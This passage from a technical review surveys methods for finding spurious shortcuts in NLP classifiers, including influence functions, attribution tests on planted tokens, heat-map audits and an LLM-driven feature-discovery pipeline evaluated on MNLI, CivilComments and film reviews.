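Comparing SNLI with MNLI can miss the negation cue, because the datasets share it and subtracting one set of scores from the other would tend to cancel it. The synonym test would not recover the cue, because replacing "nobody" with "no one" leaves the negation in place. The comparison would be more likely to flag "outdoors", which Gururangan and colleagues describe as specific to SNLI's photo captions. They suggest that the word came from the instructions, where the sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors". But "outdoors" follows from "field", so flagging it could lead to the removal of a legitimate inference.

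Genuine words that are specific to one subject cause false alarms. Wang and colleagues give the example of "delicious", which is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive but is rare in film reviews. The frequency penalty makes this worse because it lowers a word's score wherever the word is rare. Step 2 therefore partly detects differences in vocabulary. The synonym test is meant to remove such words, but the results for SST-2 suggest that many remain.

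### What human labels add

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, the source of the "Spielberg" example, uses human judgement from the start. Annotators labelled between 113 and 264 words in each of four datasets as spurious or genuine, and a second classifier learned to predict these labels for other words.

Its inputs come from matching. For each sentence s that contains a word w, the method finds the sentence s* without w whose context is most similar, using BERT's activations for the five words on either side. With labels y of 1 and −1, the estimated effect of the word is

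τ<sub>w</sub> = (1/N) Σ (y<sub>s</sub> − y<sub>s*</sub>),

where N is the number of sentences with w. A positive sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", which contributes 2 to the sum. A sentence about the direction of "spielberg" matches one about "kevin", also positive, which contributes 0. The word classifier combines τ<sub>w</sub> with measures of how close the matches are, because a poor match says little about the word.

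This classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was trained on one dataset and applied to another with the same task, it did so 70% to 74% of the time, so people may need to label words only once per task. The errors mostly involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches. Removing the words most likely to be spurious improved results by up to 20 to 30 points on examples where those words pointed to the wrong label. On the two review datasets, removing them lowered results by about 20 points on examples where they pointed to the right label.

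Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, look for genuine words rather than spurious ones. A word counts as genuine if a sentence containing it is nearly identical to another sentence with the opposite label and a different influential word, as in "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". The method then replaces the genuine words in each training text with antonyms and reverses the label. For example, it changes "boring" to "interesting" in the negative example "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" and labels the result positive. This puts "free" under both labels, which reduced its weight in the classifier from −1.41 to −0.92 even though nobody had identified it as spurious.

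About 84% of the words chosen this way were genuine, but the method found few of the genuine words. In Kindle book reviews, it found 19 of the 76 that annotators had picked out among the classifier's most influential words. The next table shows how a simple word-based classifier performed with more human help. People had rewritten the edited test reviews to reverse their sentiment.

| Source of the added training examples | IMDB, original | IMDB, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
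|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Antonyms, words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Antonyms, people choose from top words | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms, people choose from all words | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| People rewrite the training reviews | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

For IMDB, 65 words chosen by people gave accuracy 7 points higher on the edited reviews than the automatic choice did, and also raised accuracy on the original reviews. The automatic version worked less well with an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text word by word. The LSTM gained only 4 points on the edited IMDB reviews and lost 12 on the originals.

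### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Highlighting individual words cannot show that a model relies on word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so any hypothesis word that even a perfect scoring method highlighted would be an overlapping word, whether or not the model relied on overlap.

Influence functions score training examples instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics to neural networks. They estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. In the version that Han and colleagues use, the influence of a training example z on a test prediction is

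I(z) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The last factor is the push that z gives the parameters during training. H⁻¹ converts the push into a change in the trained parameters, and the first factor converts that into a change in the prediction. A positive score means that removing z should make the model less confident.

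The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and the model is fully trained. Neither assumption holds for BERT, so Han and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence in the affected prediction by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random 10% had almost no effect. Scoring all training pairs for a single prediction took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

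Han and colleagues then examined 30 HANS pairs. For "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the most influential training pairs were about other subjects, but the two sentences in each pair also shared most of their words. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve relating influence to this overlap. Its quadratic coefficient is positive if overlap is high among both the strongest supporting and the strongest opposing examples. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for the HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. When they added "not" to HANS hypotheses, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, and the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

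Han and colleagues conclude that the model detects overlap in HANS, and that negation competes with it. But the coefficient for HANS was the same whether the model predicted entailment or not. That would also happen if influence functions only retrieved training pairs that resemble the test pair. They accept that finding a pattern in influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploits it. They also had to choose overlap and negation beforehand, so the experiment tested two suspected features and did not search for new ones.

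Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, repeated the test on 1,000 HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment. The average overlap in the most influential training pair was 0.43 with plain influence functions, against 0.40 for random pairs. A version that normalises the gradients reached 0.55. Retrieving the pair with the most similar activations in the fine-tuned model reached 0.56 in a tiny fraction of the time. Using a general-purpose sentence encoder to find the most similar pair gave only 0.39, which suggests that BERT had learned to represent overlap during fine-tuning.

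Without normalisation, influence scores tend to favour the same high-loss examples whatever the test input. Yu and colleagues collected the ten most influential training examples for every MNLI test pair. For one language model, BLOOM-560m, these lists together contained only 30 different examples out of 10,000, so they reveal little about any particular prediction.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

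Even with a good list of influential examples, someone still has to work out what they have in common. To help with this, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, highlight the words in each training example that contribute most to its influence. Unlike HANS pairs, ordinary training pairs contain words that do not overlap between the two sentences, so the highlights can be informative. On HANS errors, the top highlighted word occurred in both sentences of the training pair in 72% to 81% of cases when they selected examples by similarity, compared with 38% to 40% with normalised influence functions and 17% at random.

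The same approach found a pattern in BoolQ that the researchers had not seen reported. For questions such as "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the influential training questions also had the form "Is X the same as Y?". When the researchers changed the wording to "Is X different from Y?", every correct answer reversed, but only 23% of BERT's predictions did.

In a user study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They identified 3.7% of the words from influential examples alone, 31.6% from highlighted words in the test review, and 47.0% from highlighted words in the training examples. The model had misclassified every review they saw. This reflects the approach's need for test examples on which the shortcut fails, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest limitation. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision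 Models* (2025) extends the method to images, where it located a planted patch.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions more strictly in *Under the Influence*. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one with and one without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern. They kept the test sentences that only the model trained with the pattern got right, then checked whether influence functions retrieved the training sentences responsible for the difference. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other results were related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

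These figures come from ranking training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a minimally changed, incorrect one. For two of the four patterns, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. A detector for classifiers could compare a text with its counterfactual edit in the same way, but making the edit requires already having a candidate feature.

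*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of influence functions to retrieve texts that merely look similar. It replaces the test prediction in the formula with the model's activation along a chosen direction, so the scores measure how much each training example strengthens that direction. In language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless and harmful data, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. A rough version that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction was 20 times as fast. If another method had already found the direction for a text classifier's shortcut, this method could identify the training examples that taught the classifier that shortcut.

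## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Attribution methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to a BERT model's prediction for one film review. The word "eastwood" received the highest score from the gradient method and from LIME, the lowest from gradient times input, and an intermediate one from integrated gradients. Someone who suspected that the model relied on names in the reviews could not have told from these scores whether this example supported the suspicion.

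Experimenters can plant a shortcut to test which method is right. If they make an invented word determine the label and confirm that the model relies on it, a faithful method should rank that word first.

### Two checks on a planted shortcut

Bastings and colleagues add synthetic examples to a real dataset. To make each one, they copy a random text, insert one of two tokens, #0 or #1, at a random position, and set the label to match the token. Neither token occurs in the original data. The label doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so an enthusiastic review with #0 inserted is labeled negative.

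They train two models with the same architecture, one on this mixture and the other on only the original data. They then test both models on only synthetic examples.

- The model trained on the mixture should be almost 100% accurate. The labels are unrelated to the original text, so the model can get them right only by using the tokens.
- The model trained on the original data should be at chance, which is 50% with two labels. If it did better, something other than the tokens would be giving the labels away.

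Without the second check, high accuracy on the first is weak evidence that a model relies on the planted tokens. Suppose experimenters added #1 only to reviews that were already positive and #0 only to negative ones. BERT could score well on that test while ignoring the tokens, because it is 93% accurate on SST-2 reviews without them.

In these experiments, every model trained on a mixture was at least 99.7% accurate on its synthetic test set. The attribution methods also gave very similar results on test texts whose original label contradicted the token.

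### Nine tests for two kinds of network

The experiments used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token also occurs in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the ordered pair, the researchers also put one of the two tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that neither token predicts the label by itself.

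They planted each type in SST-2, in IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, and in a collection of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. This gave nine tests, which they ran on both BERT and an LSTM. Their main measure was precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that matter (one for the single token, two for the other types):

p@k = (1 / (k·|D|)) Σ |top<sub>k</sub>(x) ∩ planted(x)|

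The sum runs over the texts x in the test set D, and top<sub>k</sub>(x) contains the k tokens that the method ranks highest. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other tenth, the top two contain only one of the planted tokens, so the text contributes 0.5. The table shows the main results, using the version of LIME with 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Planted shortcut | BERT, gradient length | BERT, gradient average | BERT, gradient × input | BERT, LIME | LSTM, gradient length | LSTM, gradient × input |
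|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
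| Wikipedia, single token | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia, token in context | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The simplest method, the length (L2 norm) of the gradient, worked best for BERT. It scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine tests and 0.87 on the hardest. In the LSTM, the same method scored close to 0.5 on every test with two tokens, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens in the LSTM but fell to 0.29 in BERT on the SST-2 version. A method that works on one architecture may therefore be nearly useless on another, and a method that reliably finds a single token may still fail when there are two.

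How researchers turn a gradient into a score matters just as much. The gradient for one word in BERT consists of 768 numbers, some positive and some negative, which can be reduced to a single score by taking their length or their average. For a gradient of only two numbers, 3 and −3, the length would be 4.2 and the average zero. Averaging BERT's gradients gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46. On SST-2, the planted token ranked first in 43% of the reviews and 13th on average, so it must have averaged about 22nd place in the rest, at or near the bottom of a typical review. Averaging apparently gave the token large scores, but often with the wrong sign.

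Integrated gradients depends on its baseline, the "empty" input from which it starts. With a baseline of zeros, its precision in BERT was the same as gradient times input's. When the researchers used BERT's mask token instead, precision on the single-token tests rose from 0.29 to 0.71 for SST-2 and from 0.59 to 0.99 for IMDB. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely helped. Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 helped LIME more, raising its precision in BERT from 0.67 to 0.98 for the single token in Wikipedia comments.

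All these figures come from one training run per model. The contrast between 0.99 and 0.43 recurs on all nine tests and is unlikely to be due to chance, but a smaller gap, such as that between 0.71 and 0.77, might not appear in a second run. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the protocol for each new task and model rather than trusting a general ranking of methods.

### The dispute over a 12% score

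Pezeshkpour and colleagues used planted shortcuts to test their method, which highlights words in influential training examples. In the July 2021 version of their paper, they added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the SST training data, then counted how often each attribution method ranked the planted word first.

The combined method has two automatic forms. One retrieves the training examples in the top and bottom 10% by influence on a prediction, takes the most highlighted word from each, and counts how often each word recurs. The other trains a small classifier on word counts to tell the most influential examples from the least influential, and reports the words with the largest weights.

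Another test used a natural cue, the ratings in some IMDB reviews. The measure was how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words.

| Method | Planted word ranked first | Rating in top five |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient, test review only | 12.1% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients, test review only | 13.5% | 78% |
| Recurring words, similar training examples, gradient | 48.7% | 84% |
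| Recurring words, similar training examples, integrated gradients | 46.8% | 53% |
| Recurring words, influence functions, gradient | 50.6% | 98% |
| Recurring words, influence functions, integrated gradients | 30.1% | 78% |
| Word-count classifier, similar training examples | 99.0% | 99% |
| Word-count classifier, influence functions | 67.0% | 48% |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues took this as evidence for combining the two kinds of attribution. Bastings and colleagues objected that the scores of 12% and 13% came from a poor configuration. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had averaged the gradient's components because an average, unlike the gradient's length, has a sign, but the length worked best for BERT.

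The objection is right about the configuration, but the configuration probably does not explain the whole result. In Bastings and colleagues' single-token test on SST-2, the averaged gradient, also computed from the output before conversion to probabilities, found the token 41% of the time, more than three times the 12.1% figure.

Another difference between the experiments may explain the rest. Pezeshkpour and colleagues added "dragon" only to reviews that were already positive, so the reviewer's own words pointed to the same label. They did not report a test in which only the planted word indicated the label. If BERT relied on "superb" at least as much as on "dragon", a method that ranked "superb" first would have been correct, but they would have counted it as a failure.

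The 99% is also hard to interpret because the most influential training examples may mostly have one label and the least influential ones the other. The word "dragon" would then separate the two groups well because it occurs only in positive reviews, whether or not BERT uses it.

The test with ratings is better supported because Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked that the model used the ratings. Removing the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of 100 reviews, and replacing it with the most extreme rating for the opposite opinion changed it in 38%. The ordinary gradient methods did much better in this test, although ranking the rating in the top five is easier than ranking it first.

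They ran a similar check on tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, with no planted shortcuts. Their combined method flagged "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is" as candidate shortcuts. Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "trash" changed 5.0%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This shows that the model used these tokens, but it may have been right to use some of them.

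### When the user does not know the shortcut

A test with a planted shortcut is easy to score because the experimenters know which word to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters. They used only images, specifically X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images of a single class.

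To test whether a model relied on the planted signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

They then compared heat maps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity. The table gives results for the hospital tag.

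| Heat maps compared | Hands, gradient | Hands, integrated gradients | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, integrated gradients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spurious model on an image with the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on an image with the tag, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal models on an image without the tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

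The first row shows that heat maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. The second shows that they can also raise false alarms, since they highlighted the tag for models that did not use it. For dogs, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). Blur was harder to detect than the tag with every method, even for someone who knew about it.

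The third row represents an auditor who has only ordinary images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not reveal the problem. But the similarity between the two models' maps is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. In practice, an auditor with a single model has no normal model to compare it with, and might not know what a difference meant.

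They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a model that classified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of a model that relied on a spurious signal was 3 with each of three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. With the warning, only TCAV brought the median below the midpoint, to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies in advance.

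Part of the argument from these experiments applies to text, although the numbers do not. Word attribution scores only the words in the text being examined, so an auditor who examines texts without "#0" will never see it highlighted. Bastings and colleagues' test texts all contained the planted tokens, so their high precision applies only if the auditor happens to examine texts with the shortcut. Background blur also has counterparts in text, such as length or tone, which belong to no particular word.

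It is still unclear whether false alarms are as common in text. Bastings and colleagues trained models on data without the planted tokens, but used these models only to check the protocol. They did not report how often attribution methods highlight a token that the model has not learned to use.

### A classifier trained to read explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people fail to see it. They first objected to Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures. In an artificial test, they compared ideal heat maps, which highlighted exactly what each model used, with pure noise, and the measure hardly distinguished the two. On images with no planted signal, the similarity between spurious and normal models was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

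Their alternative is to train a second classifier to recognise spurious models from their explanations:

1. For each planted signal, train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that do not, all from different random starting points.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model produced it.
3. Test the classifier on new images and on the 60 models it has not seen. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

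A score of 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information, for any type of explanation. In the artificial test, the ideal heat maps scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512.

Cardozo and colleagues then applied real methods to two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. They used integrated gradients to produce the heat maps. Influential examples are the training images that contributed most to a prediction, and concepts are named properties that another method extracts from the model.

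| Planted signal | dSprites, heat maps | dSprites, influential examples | dSprites, concepts | 3dshapes, heat maps | 3dshapes, influential examples | 3dshapes, concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.887 | 0.715 | 1.00 | 0.675 | 0.595 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.881 | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.867 | 0.720 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.744 | 0.987 | 0.703 | 0.569 |

All the scores exceed 0.5. For heat maps on 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. The maps for those images showed nothing that a person could obviously use.

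This is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' user study, since explanations can contain information that people cannot see. But the shortcut was "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the classifier had learned from 140 models with labels for the same signal it later had to detect. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each signal and did not report whether one trained on squares would recognise a model that relied on stripes. An auditor with one finished text classifier has no such collection of models. The method also gives only a yes or no answer, without naming the feature or locating it for steering.

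### Shortcuts that are harder to find

The tokens Bastings and colleagues planted are easier to detect than most natural shortcuts because they never occur in ordinary text, they determine the label completely, and an attribution method can highlight them. Negation in MNLI is much less reliable. In the counts rebuilt earlier, only 53% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. A model will usually combine such a weak cue with other evidence, and then there is no way to know how high a correct attribution ranking should place it. Adebayo and colleagues' measure, the share of predictions that change when the signal is added, still makes sense in that case.

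Planted shortcuts are slightly more realistic when they are ordinary words. For their user study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted first names, pronouns, and adjectives such as "dramatic" and "mysterious". The adjectives were equally common in positive and negative reviews before the planting.

Grunenwald and colleagues went further. Their study tests a training method, IRM, rather than a detector, but its datasets show how to plant more difficult shortcuts. They varied the reason why a cue and a label go together:

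- **The label produces the cue.** Each label has its own word, such as "moon" or "sun" for reviews of books on Amazon. The researchers inserted the word before every occurrence of common words such as "the" and "of", which spread it through the whole text. It agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **A hidden cause produces both.** An unobserved variable changed some of the labels, and also determined the inserted word, with an error rate of 1% or 10%. Something similar could happen if texts from one website had a recognisable style and also went to annotators who favoured one label.
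- **Selection creates the correlation.** The researchers inserted nothing. They kept mostly those texts in which an existing property matched the label, such as long plot summaries for romances and short ones for thrillers.

The last design uses a known cue that does not correspond to any word a detector could highlight. The cue was length in the film summaries and AG News articles, and the star rating in the book reviews. Precision at k cannot be computed for a property like length, so a detector would have to describe it in some way other than highlighting words.

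These datasets also show why planting a cue is not enough to create a shortcut. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained with the standard method, before and after the researchers reversed the cue.

| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The label produces the cue | 81.4% → 11.7% | 81.0% → 41.7% | 81.2% → 14.7% |
| A hidden cause produces both | 86.9% → 50.1% | 86.2% → 24.4% | 74.0% → 62.2% |
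| Selection | 84.3% → 54.4% | 92.6% → 75.6% | 79.4% → 20.9% |

The drops measure reliance only approximately because the test sets also differ in other ways. Even so, selection by length caused a far larger drop for film genres than for news topics, so failing to report length is a more serious miss for film genres. IRM, which was given the environments, scored between 63.8% and 83.6% after the reversal in all nine cases.

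Reliance on a cue also depends on how well the genuine evidence predicts the labels. In a separate comparison on news topics, Grunenwald and colleagues randomly changed a growing share of the training labels before inserting the words. After they reversed the cue, a model trained the standard way was 80.7% accurate with no labels changed, 64.5% with 10% changed, and 30.9% with 25% changed. A detector could therefore look better or worse on the same planted word depending on label noise, which is a reason to measure the model's reliance every time.

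They also planted actors' names in film reviews, and used the natural link between gender and occupation in *Bias in Bios*. For the biographies, they chose pairs of occupations and, again without inserting words, resampled the texts so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender most common in their occupation. The test data contained only people of the gender less common in their occupation. Standard training averaged 28.3% on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4% on the five with the least similar, so the model seems to have relied more on gender when the occupations were hard to tell apart. The researchers had to change a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive predictor at all.

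This kind of resampling keeps the language natural while fixing the strength of the correlation. It does not produce a complete list of the words a detector should find, because names, pronouns and many other expressions can reveal gender. Grunenwald and colleagues describe even their inserted cues as stand-ins for the more diffuse shortcuts in real text. They trained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen, smaller version of BERT and ran no attribution methods, so their results do not show whether the gradient's length would still reveal a weak cue spread across many words.

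## Language models that propose features and test them by editing text

A language model can describe features that aren't tied to a single word, such as the length of a sentence or the overlap between two sentences. In Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, *UNMASK*, the language model writes each feature as a short Python expression that is true or false for any text. The pipeline uses the same expression to count the feature in the training data, check that an edit has removed it, and sort examples into groups for retraining.

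### From a proposal to a confirmed shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on 5,000 MNLI pairs, balanced across the three labels. The steps below follow the list of 21 negation words, which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction.

1. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch that the task does not require. This produced 625 candidates. One of them was true if the hypothesis contained "never", "no", "not", "didn't" or any of 17 other words.
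2. A program merges candidates with nearly identical descriptions, which left 395. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each expression does what its description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. After this repair, 301 candidates remained. A second round of merging, for expressions that are similar and true of mostly the same examples, left 172.
3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a feature and a label would be at least this strongly associated by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava apply it to all 516 combinations of feature and label in 70% of the data, then repeat it on the other 30%. The negation list passed both times.
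4. They score the surviving features by odds ratio, by how often the feature occurs with its label, and by how often it predicts that label correctly. They keep the top ten that do not largely coincide. The negation list came eighth.
5. They screen each feature on examples where it points to the wrong label. For the negation list, these are entailed or neutral hypotheses that contain a listed word. The feature passes if the model predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the feature. All ten features passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
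6. GPT-4o rewrites contradictions that contain a listed word so that the word disappears but the pair remains a contradiction. The Python expression checks the removal. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If a check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. This gave usable edits of 421 different pairs.
7. They measure the shift in the predicted probability, Δp = p(contradiction | edited pair) − p(contradiction | original pair). A feature counts as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is significant at the 1% level. For the negation list, BERT's average drop was 7.9 points, and RoBERTa also passed.

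The third step needs a correction for the large number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/516. It accepts that result and all those before it, which is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them at 5% or less. The largest p-value it accepted here was 0.004. The stricter Bonferroni correction that Gardner and colleagues used would have set the cutoff at about 0.0001.

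The drop averaged 7.9 points, but individual shifts varied widely. The test statistic and the number of pairs imply a standard deviation of roughly 28 points. Many edits probably had little effect on the prediction, while some changed it drastically.

The whole procedure cost about $10 in language model fees. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery steps with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, eight of its final ten features matched GPT-4o's.

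### Which features the models used

On MNLI, the edits confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs. Three word-overlap features caused the largest drops in BERT, between 11.4 and 15.0 points. One of them is true if the two sentences share more than two words, which happens in 88.5% of entailed pairs. To remove it, the editor has to replace most of the shared words and still preserve the entailment. The resulting pair may simply be harder to classify, so part of the 15-point drop may not come from a shortcut.

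The failure of the "always" and "never" feature, which has an odds ratio of 10.01, is no evidence that the models ignore it. Ravuru and Srivastava present the failure as proof that a strong correlation need not lead to use, but their test had only 27 pairs and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in BERT. With about 70 pairs, the same effect would have passed. Every hypothesis with this feature also contains "never", "none" or "no", which are all on the negation list that both models use.

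Similar caution applies to the three features that only BERT used. One of them is a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. RoBERTa's average shift for this feature was practically zero over 78 pairs, which is a real difference between the models. For the other two features, RoBERTa's predictions moved in the same direction as BERT's, but the shifts were not significant over 75 and 47 pairs.

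MNLI is also an easy test of discovery because researchers have written about its negation and overlap cues since 2018, and GPT-4o's training data probably included some of that work. A planted shortcut that appears in no publication would be a stricter test.

On CivilComments, the only tracked identities missing from the final ten features were "male" and "female". Edits confirmed all ten for both models, with drops of 24 to 67 points. However, the editor removed every detected feature from a comment at once. If a comment contained both a religious term and an insult, the drop after removing both counted towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the figures as upper limits on what each feature contributes. When they removed one feature at a time, all but interjections still passed for BERT.

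### Retraining with the detected features

Detected features can replace feature labels in methods that need groups. One such method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, retrains only the network's output layer, using data with groups of equal size. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups by running their expressions on the training set, then compared this with simpler ways of finding features. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

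| Source of the groups for DFR | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No retraining | 58.97% ± 1.32 |
| Ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information | 64.80% ± 6.91 |
| Language-model proposals, no statistical tests | 65.10% ± 4.21 |
| Word statistics, filtered by *UNMASK*'s tests | 68.19% ± 0.85 |
| *UNMASK*, all ten features | 70.67% ± 2.79 |
| *UNMASK*, nine features that passed individually | 71.84% ± 1.94 |
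| Hand-labelled groups (published figure) | 70.1% |

The difference between 71.84% and 70.1% is within the variation between runs, so the two are best treated as equal. This is still a good result for the automatic method, because it had no identity labels for its training groups. It beats filtered word statistics by 3.65 points with nine features and by about 2.5 with ten.

Under product-of-experts training, the order reversed. The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, all of them insults, gave 69.34%, and *UNMASK*'s features gave 65.96%. For all eight identities, *UNMASK*'s features made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones, compared with the average of the three simpler sources. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that *UNMASK*'s features suppress the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, so BERT flags fewer harmless comments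 but misses more abuse. Averaged over all 16 groups, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points.

On HANS, product-of-experts training with *UNMASK*'s features raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%. Using the ten words with the highest mutual information instead raised it to 60.5%, even though single words cannot express overlap between sentences. About 8 of the 11 points gained therefore did not depend on finding the overlap feature. The comparison is rough, since each simpler source of features had only one training run and *UNMASK*'s three runs varied by about 4 points.

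Erasing the confirmed features from a model's activations had mixed results. Ravuru and Srivastava did this to BERT with LEACE, a method that removes the directions a linear classifier could use to detect a feature. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points, and worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 35.2%. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy did not change. For BERT on CivilComments, the same kind of erasure raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. The drop on MNLI fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that models also need negation and overlap for legitimate inferences.

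DFR reduced BERT's average response to the MNLI edits by 62%, but the model's worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell to 37.9%. A model's response to an edit can shrink because it has stopped using a shortcut or because its predictions have become worse or less confident in general.

### The zero result on film reviews

On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava could test five features in SST-2 and eight in IMDB, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average shifts were 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB. The researchers consider this the correct outcome because words such as "superb" express a review's sentiment and are therefore genuine features.

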